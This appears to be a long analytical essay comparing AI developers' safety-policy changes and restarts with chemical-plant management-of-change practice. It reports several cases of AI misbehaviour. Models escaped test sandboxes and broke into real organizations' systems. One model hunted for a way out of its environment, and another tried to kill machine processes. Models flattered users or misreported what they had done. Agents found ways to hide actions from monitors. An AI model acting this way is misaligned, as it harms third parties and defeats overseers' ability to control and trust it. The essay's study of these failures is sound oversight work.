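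A colleague reviewing this change might have asked what happens after a theft. If one employee steals the weights and posts them online, anyone can get a copy without safeguards, and the company cannot recall it, whereas it can often patch a jailbreak. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely but does not limit the damage from one. Anthropic may have considered this and judged the chance low enough, but in the entry it wrote only that these employees do not significantly affect the level of risk, and gave no estimate.

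Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 protections. The company had narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. People often notice a badly drafted requirement when they are about to apply it, and that may be what happened here. It is also possible that the company could not meet the old standard in time. The changelog does not mention the coming release, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. At a chemical plant, a reviewer would normally see what work was waiting on a request, and would know to look harder at one that arrived a week before start-up.

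### Dropping the promise to pause

The central commitment of Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

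Under version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to this unilaterally. It now distinguishes what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strongest protections are in the industry recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

The entry for this change is one of the shortest in the changelog. It calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. Anthropic's update page offers redlines (copies with every change marked) for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite may have been unreadable, but without one, readers have to compare the old and new documents themselves to find out which promises disappeared.

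In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) explains the change by saying that more than two years of experience had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The main argument, in the policy itself, is that the total risk from AI depends on several developers, so if one of them pauses while the others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

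Two conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of every competitor with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. The company may therefore have to judge how far ahead it is when admitting to a lead would oblige it to slow down.

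Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode later included the rewrite in a list of criticisms of the company. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objected that version 3 abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also called the company's separate compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with no binding provisions on internal use of models. If he is right, the compliance framework, which California can enforce, leaves out some of the risks that are hardest for outsiders to observe.

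According to thezvi, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that both the rewrite and the compliance framework were necessary for flexibility, and that a fair judgment should include the costly things Anthropic had done for safety. For example, he said the company had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use for hacking. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but it doesn't really answer Calvin's objection that the company is no longer bound to do so.

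GovAI gives the change a qualified defence, arguing that a commitment a company would not keep is of little use. Outsiders are indeed better off knowing now if the board would have abandoned the promise under pressure anyway. But a promise that might eventually fail can still affect behaviour, because breaking it publicly is embarrassing and people plan their work to avoid that. Anthropic itself credits the old policy with acting as a "forcing function" for difficult safety work.

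A process-safety engineer would probably have asked about alternatives. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the commitment and specified the conditions under which the board might suspend it. That would have been closer to a temporary change, with a trigger, an approver and a way to reverse it. Anthropic would probably reply that everyone would then have understood the commitment to be conditional. That may be so, but the record would have included a date on which someone had to show that the condition had been met.

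Version 3.0 also introduced a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would cause much of the risk anyway. This matches the approver to the risk, as CSB recommends for plants. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that what a company will do alone can legitimately differ from what it wants everyone to do, and notes that readers can judge the new system by the first report, which came out with it.

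### Small revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and some of the revisions tightened it. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

The revisions to the threshold for automated AI research are harder to classify. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress in AI. In version 3.0, the second test could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that the rate of progress itself must double. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so this version of the test is probably harder to meet.

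In the footnotes' example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

In version 3.4, Anthropic also says it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown in other progress. For example, progress without AI's help might slow from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and AI tools might bring it back up to 9. The tools would have doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that progress might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

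That is a reasonable definition of a runaway acceleration. But the same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable", and so when the two conditional promises to delay apply. It also helps determine when the company must submit a heavily redacted Risk Report to outside review. Making the threshold harder to reach delays these duties, which the changelog does not mention. The 2001 reviewers at Geismar made a similar mistake with the new valves.

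Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who see a full Risk Report. Anthropic previously had to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it must share that report with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. The company explains that some information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive, and that it has more staff than before. This is a reasonable concern, since secrets are hard to keep among several thousand people.

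But employees also act as a check on redactions. Reports on highly capable models must get outside review when the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides whether a report omits that much, and Anthropic notes that many employees will have read the full text and can object. Two hundred readers may be enough, but the company does not say how it will choose them or whether it considered the effect on this check. The same version of the framework requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public report, which partly makes up for the loss.

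Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers who want to learn about the company's risks will see the changes without looking for a changelog.

Risk Reports must also cover changes in practice, and this requirement is the closest Anthropic comes to management of change (MOC). When a report describes a protection, the company commits to either keep it or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes, as opposed to temporary ones, do not significantly increase the risk. The next report must then discuss how the changes affected overall risk. The policy therefore distinguishes temporary from permanent changes and requires an assessment of their effects, which is more than any of the three legal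 regimes requires of a justification. But if Anthropic relaxed a protection the day after publishing a report, it could wait almost six months to report the change and assess its effects. It also decides for itself which changes are noteworthy.

Anthropic keeps another record for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for improving its protections. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to make one easier just because it cannot achieve it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target dates of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders paid to look for them. Anthropic set it in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027 and marked it complete on 6 October. Because the old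 text remains available, anyone can compare the result with the original goal, a comparison that creeping change makes difficult.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

Google DeepMind made its framework partly conditional on other companies' actions a year before Anthropic did. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, it presented its protections as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not explain how it would decide that others had fallen short, or how anyone would learn that it had stopped following a recommendation.

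Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind's announcement concentrated on additions, including a new threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and more attention to models used inside the company. These are improvements, but companies tend to announce what they add, so a reader looking for a relaxation needs a changelog that also lists what they removed.

OpenAI wrote a more detailed condition when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed. It would then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

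As written, this clause resembles MOC more closely than anything in Anthropic's changelog, because OpenAI promised to check the facts and assess the effect before loosening anything. A change record would still need an end date and the name of the person who decides. If a competitor released a dangerous model in March and withdrew it in June, the clause would not oblige OpenAI to restore its original requirements. Comparing each change with the last approved state is also a problem here. If two companies kept relaxing their requirements a little in response to each other, each staying slightly more careful than its rival had just been, both could end up with much weaker requirements than they started with.

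The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI did give a reason, saying it would address persuasion in other ways, such as through its rules on how models should behave and its ban on using them for political campaigning. A reviewer would want to know whether those rules require testing before release, as the framework does. If they don't, the change also removed an evaluation requirement.

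xAI shows how a company can relax a commitment without editing a word. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May, and the company published its new framework in August. Delaying a safeguard counts as a relaxation, much as Kuraray's postponement of its automatic emergency valve did, but a changelog would not have caught this one because no text had changed. Someone has to keep a list of promises with dates and check it when the dates come round.

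The August version was more specific in places. For example, xAI said it would aim for a model that lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A numerical target like this makes later weakening easy to spot, even if the target is hardly demanding. Any reader could see a change from "half" to "two thirds", but a change from "low" to "acceptable" could pass as editing.

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the French nonprofit SaferAI, gave the twelve companies' frameworks overall scores between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would still have scored only 52%. They also found that some commitments in the published documents had apparently weakened without explanation. The companies may still have had reasons, and some may have excellent internal records that nobody outside has seen.

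### Scoring four changes against the American rule

The table below compares four of Anthropic's changes with the five matters OSHA lists. The scores involve judgment and measure only whether the company published something on each point. A "yes" for technical basis means Anthropic gave a specific reason, even if it was weak. The scores probably overstate how much the industry as a whole publishes, because Anthropic appears to publish more than its competitors.

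The company documented its reasons for the changes best and their effects on safety worst. It argued that excluding insiders would not significantly affect the level of risk and that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, but it quantified neither claim, so both changes get "partly" for safety impact. For the longer testing interval and the narrower circulation of Risk Reports, it explained why each old rule was inconvenient or risky but did not assess what the new one might miss.

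OSHA's "operating procedures" translate fairly easily into the rules that staff must follow after the change. These rules are clear in most entries. The entry on insiders is an exception, because it changes who the security team must defend against without specifying which controls the team may now drop.

None of the four changes has an end date or a review date. That is normal for a permanent change, but it would have been sensible to promise to revisit the six-month interval once testing became faster. The policy names the people who must approve any revision, but the entries do not record when they approved the changes, what the trust advised or whether anyone disagreed.

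| Change | Technical basis | Safety impact | Procedures | Time period | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval extended from three months to six (October 2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Start date only | General rule only |
| More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Start date only | General rule only |
| Unilateral commitment to pause dropped (February 2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Start date only | General rule only |
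| Unredacted Risk Reports shared with fewer staff (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Start date only | General rule only |

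## What is recorded when safeguards on a live AI system are loosened or a halted one is restarted?

California requires a developer to justify a change to its safety framework. The requirement does not cover the more common decisions made under that framework, such as retraining a chatbot, running a model without its filters for a test, or restarting training after an accident. Most of what outsiders know about such decisions comes from posts that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish, usually after something had gone wrong. A company may have reviewed a change thoroughly and published nothing about it, so a gap in these posts is not evidence that no review took place.

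### The ChatGPT update that testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

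OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and combining them into one model. This update included adjustments to make better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own.

The flattery probably arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

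Suppose the main signal carried 80% of the total weight before the update, and the new signals reduced its share to 60%. Nobody would have changed the main signal itself or asked to loosen a safeguard, but the model would have had a weaker incentive to disagree with people. A change request that described only the new signals would have hidden this effect, much as the request at Geismar drew attention to the valves.

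OpenAI reviewed the combined model. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

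OpenAI went with the good numbers over a vague unease, as many companies would have. But the user trial was a bit like the sensor in Baltimore, which accurately measured the wrong part of the reactor. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and a flattering model would presumably do well on that.

OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call" a week later, and its account contains much of what a change record would: the reasons for the adjustments, the tests, the doubts and the steps taken to reverse the update. It leaves out who made the decision and whether anyone had to answer the testers. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. The software developer Simon Willison had criticized the company's first explanation as "relatively thin", but Willison (2025)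 was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good postmortem on a service outage. It does resemble one, but it was written after the release and so could not have prevented it.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. It seems to have kept at least part of that promise. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives two reasons: the model was more deceptive about what it had or had not done, and it tended to push ahead without asking permission. But Astra had done badly on tests for such behaviour. The promise would be harder to keep for a model that had excellent scores but seemed slightly odd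 to a few experienced people.

### Running a model without its safeguards

Developers also remove safeguards on purpose, to find out what a model can do. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability without the filters and monitoring that come with its released products, because those would hide the ability it is trying to measure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), testing this way is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A process-safety engineer would call that containment the design basis for running the model without those safeguards.

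In several of these tests, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. This happened because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations while trying to complete their exercises. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real computers.

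Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic searched its records. It searched them because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July 2026 that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

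The earliest of the three dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that the incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. In August, while gathering records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone undetected even longer. It was in a set of tests that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An accurate list of test environments and their actual connections would have made the first search much easier.

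This case suggests that a change form should ask who tried to reach the internet from the test environment, and when. If the form had asked only whether the environment was connected, someone at Anthropic would probably have answered no in good faith. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, sets out similar practices for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It says they should verify the configuration before every evaluation, tell the model which targets it may attack, and watch the run so that a monitor can stop it. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its assigned target may look for another.

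Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The propane team in the earlier example found much the same problem when it realized that the gauge and the alarm shared a sensor. But checking the configuration would not have helped in a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. Testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions. The reviewers of that test would have needed to ask what the model might do with that access.

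In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. After more analysis, it revised that view and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been too willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also concedes that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Correcting the network settings would be a sufficient remedy only if the settings were the whole problem. METR has signed an initial eight-week agreement to investigate independently.

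The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an even longer gap, in which the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. Because the filters had never run on those chats, there may have been no loosening, and so no change to review. A plant would look for this kind of gap with a display of every safety device currently out of service. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a list of every route by which people can reach a model, with the safeguards that run on each.

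Anthropic is building internal controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

### What the companies checked before restarting

The closest chemical-plant parallel to restarting a halted AI system is the pre-startup safety review, the last check before a modified process runs. OpenAI and Anthropic described several restarts in the summer of 2026, in quite different amounts of detail.

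The first involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that the model was persistent enough to find ways around its limits. It once spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment to post its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI paused employees' access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.

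Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. This is a sensible check because it tests the repaired system on the failures that led to the halt. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

It gives no figures for either result, and it notes that a model may not repeat the same behaviour in a replay. The severity ratings also involve considerable judgment. In one case rated minor, the model tried to shut down every process it could on a machine, and nothing happened only because the command timed out. Perhaps nothing important was running there, but another rater might have judged the case more severe based on what the model attempted.

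OpenAI adds that the first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and that it has kept adjusting them to interrupt people less often "without weakening the safeguards". MOC is meant for changes like this. A monitor that raises fewer alarms may have become more accurate, or it may be missing more, and the only way to know is to measure the misses before and after each adjustment. OpenAI may well do this, but its post contains no such measurements. Its only evidence from use is that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. That is weak evidence if serious attempts are rare.

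The next halt followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then reviewed each affected workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed more work first. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

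Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At Torrance, a manager asked whether the leaking valve invalidated the variance, and work went on without an answer. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the lack of an answer would itself have been a reason to stop.

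OpenAI also published an estimate that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a lot when computing power is scarce, so somebody will eventually propose reducing it. Because OpenAI has published both the estimate and the reason for the rule, people will be able to check that proposal against them.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 18 August it said it was first doing smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the restart in half a sentence, stating that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Those requirements concerned the training environment. The explanation does not mention the evidence about the model's behaviour, which had been part of the condition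 for restarting ten days earlier.

OpenAI probably had some evidence to support the restart. In the same post, it reports a test with decoy targets, in which an older model tried to attack the decoys 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this result as evidence that Astra was ready for release, but the run it restarted was for future versions of Astra. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI met its original condition or settled for a narrower one. A restart record listing the original conditions and the evidence for each could have shown which.

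Anthropic restarted in stages too. It had paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training environments. It then built a filter that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained closed until someone could review them by hand, and others until the filter was improved. This level of detail is more useful than a general statement that training has resumed, because people can see what is still missing.

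Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the July incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, it found, but a set of monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model's own reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this failure, and anyone reviewing a future proposal to rely more on the monitors that review records should read about it first.

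The closest match to a pre-startup safety review came earlier, in April 2026, when Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month after it had begun producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each environment that needed fixing had to be recertified before it could be used in another training run.

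Even so, some flawed environments stayed in use too long because human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Each dismissal in effect approves the environment for continued use, so it seems reasonable to ask the reviewer to record a reason.

None of these posts names the person who approved a restart. Anyone judging the decision would want to know whether that person was a senior executive with no stake in the schedule or the manager whose project was waiting.

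### The end of the September pause

OpenAI had to stop again in September, about three weeks after restarting its largest run. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had announced stronger isolation from the internet the month before. The incident shows that announcing a requirement is different from confirming that every machine meets it. The August checks were not necessarily careless, since one wrong setting is easy to miss in a large and changing system.

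OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It had first set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI reported that these agents had used unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring before restarting.

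Of OpenAI's restarts that year, this one has the best published evidence of a real check, because the check found serious problems. Rather alarmingly, systems that OpenAI had spent August strengthening still had several ways out. The company concluded only that the agents had not found an easy way onto the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors. That leaves open the possibility of a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

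OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so nobody outside could question the reasons beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may have done everything it said, but at Geismar the tracking system listed a repair as complete for more than three years with half of the work undone, which an on-site check would have revealed.

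OpenAI has since described the pause as a choice that set it back against competitors, made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A company that stops because of a particular flaw can check whether the flaw is gone. The conditions for resuming are much less clear after a more general delay, so it helps to write them down at the start.

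### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI proposed a procedure that would cover many of these gaps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training, when the model's behaviour is less certain.

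The details summarized in 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, go well beyond paragraph (l). Someone from a different team must write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

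The dissent report may be the best part. Executives with vetoes could each rely on the others to check the case, as the managers at Torrance may have done. But if one person has the job of finding fault and the team has to reply in writing, a doubt like the one the GPT-4o testers had is much harder to leave unanswered.

卜淑情 also describes two ways for a run to stop after approval. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm within a set time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. For this to work, the safety case has to state its assumptions clearly enough for people to recognize when one has failed.

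The procedure might miss a small change in the middle of a run. Suppose a team makes a monitor less sensitive because it keeps interrupting training at night. They are not starting a run, and nobody has found a new flaw, so they may not think of the safety case. Accident investigators repeatedly found the same oversight at chemical plants, where people thought they were just solving a problem. OpenAI could cover such changes by requiring the team to recheck the safety case whenever anyone weakens a safeguard that the case relies on.

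The public would see little of this beyond the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Auditors and internal overseers, such as the board's safety committee, would have access to the safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability. thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought that, if OpenAI fully implemented it, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice, which seems a fair assessment.

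Training resumed three days after OpenAI published the proposal. The Tribune's report on the restart lists the testing, repairs and improved monitoring that preceded it, but does not mention a safety case. By 18 November the company had adopted at least part of the idea. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so it is not entirely clear who has to agree before a model advances.

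The same post states much more firmly that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access. If OpenAI later allows exceptions, anyone will be able to see that it has relaxed this limit and ask why. The company already expects to loosen some limits. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared industry standards to cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and that these caps could be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows. They have not settled how to enforce the caps or what role governments might play.

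## Is an AI system enough like a chemical plant for the procedure to work?

Management of change (MOC) already applies when a chemical plant brings in an AI system. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industrial plants, lists MOC among the conditions for any deployment. Whether MOC also suits the companies that build AI is much less clear, because it relies on things, such as a design, that plants have and AI developers mostly lack.

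### What a reviewer can compare a change with

The reviewers of the propane bypass could look up how full the vessel was supposed to get and why the relief valve was that size. Reviewers of a language model have no such reference, because nobody has written down the right answer to most of the questions it will receive. Its developers train it on examples and then find out what it does.

System safety is an engineering discipline that studies how accidents arise when people, machines and software interact. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, argued in 2012 that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years stemmed from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The worst problems arose when nobody understood what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies her lessons to AI, presents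 large language models as the clearest example of this problem.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a later policy brief, goes further. It argues that safety is a property of a whole system in use, so calling software safe means little without specifying where and by whom it will be used. A general-purpose model has no single setting, and the brief calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a looser filter makes such a model less safe.

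The best reply is that MOC would govern the safeguards, which people can specify even when they can't specify the model. A developer can write down that a filter screens every question from the public, what score triggers a block, and that the filter may miss at most 5% of a fixed set of attacks. The developer can also specify when tests must happen and who may use the unfiltered model. Dobbe's own aviation example supports this approach. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but flying can still be safe because pilots get fresh measurements in the air and train for sudden changes.

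Dobbe could fairly answer that a filter can meet its specification while people come to harm. If the developer connects the model to equipment in a biology laboratory, the filter still misses 5% of attacks, but each miss is more dangerous. The specification therefore has to cover where people use the model and what it can control, and a change to either should prompt a new review of the filter. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins its questions about AI safety frameworks with "What is the system?", and a change form for AI should probably start with the same question.

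*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) offers a practical way to answer that question. The researchers analysed a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They set the boundary of each analysis around the processes of building and using the system, because developers control the data and the design but not what a model learns. For the image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one output. A developer could likewise review a looser biology filter for a few specific kinds of user, though it would have to acknowledge that the review left out other kinds.

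The exemption for replacements in kind doesn't transfer well to AI systems. Two valves that meet the same specification behave alike for most purposes, but two versions of a filter can each miss 5% of attacks and miss different ones. If the account monitor behind the filter is good at catching only the attacks that the old version missed, more attacks will get past both once the new version is in use. A developer could safely exempt restoring an identical copy of the software, but a retrained filter needs at least a short review, even if its miss rate hasn't changed.

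### Finding hazards without physics

A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum at Anacortes was still too hot to open, but a reviewer has no equation for predicting how many more attacks will succeed if a developer moves a filter's threshold.

Regulators of older industries have also decided how much risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and these don't measure how likely anyone is to cause harm with it.

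Evidence about AI safeguards is also thin. Many of the safeguards are only a few years old, and public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they mostly contain incidents that attracted attention. Tests can mislead too. A capable model may behave differently under test, unlike a pressure gauge, which gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present. Small changes in wording can also shift the results, and testers may give a model fewer tools than later users will have.

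All this makes a hazard review harder, but reviewers don't always need a formula. The propane team found its main problem by reading a drawing. A bigger worry is that AI developers may not look for hazards in any organized way. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method.

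System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with a colleague, is one candidate. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They ask whether each control action could be dangerous if it is taken, omitted, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued for too long. Finally, they look for circumstances that could lead to those mistakes.

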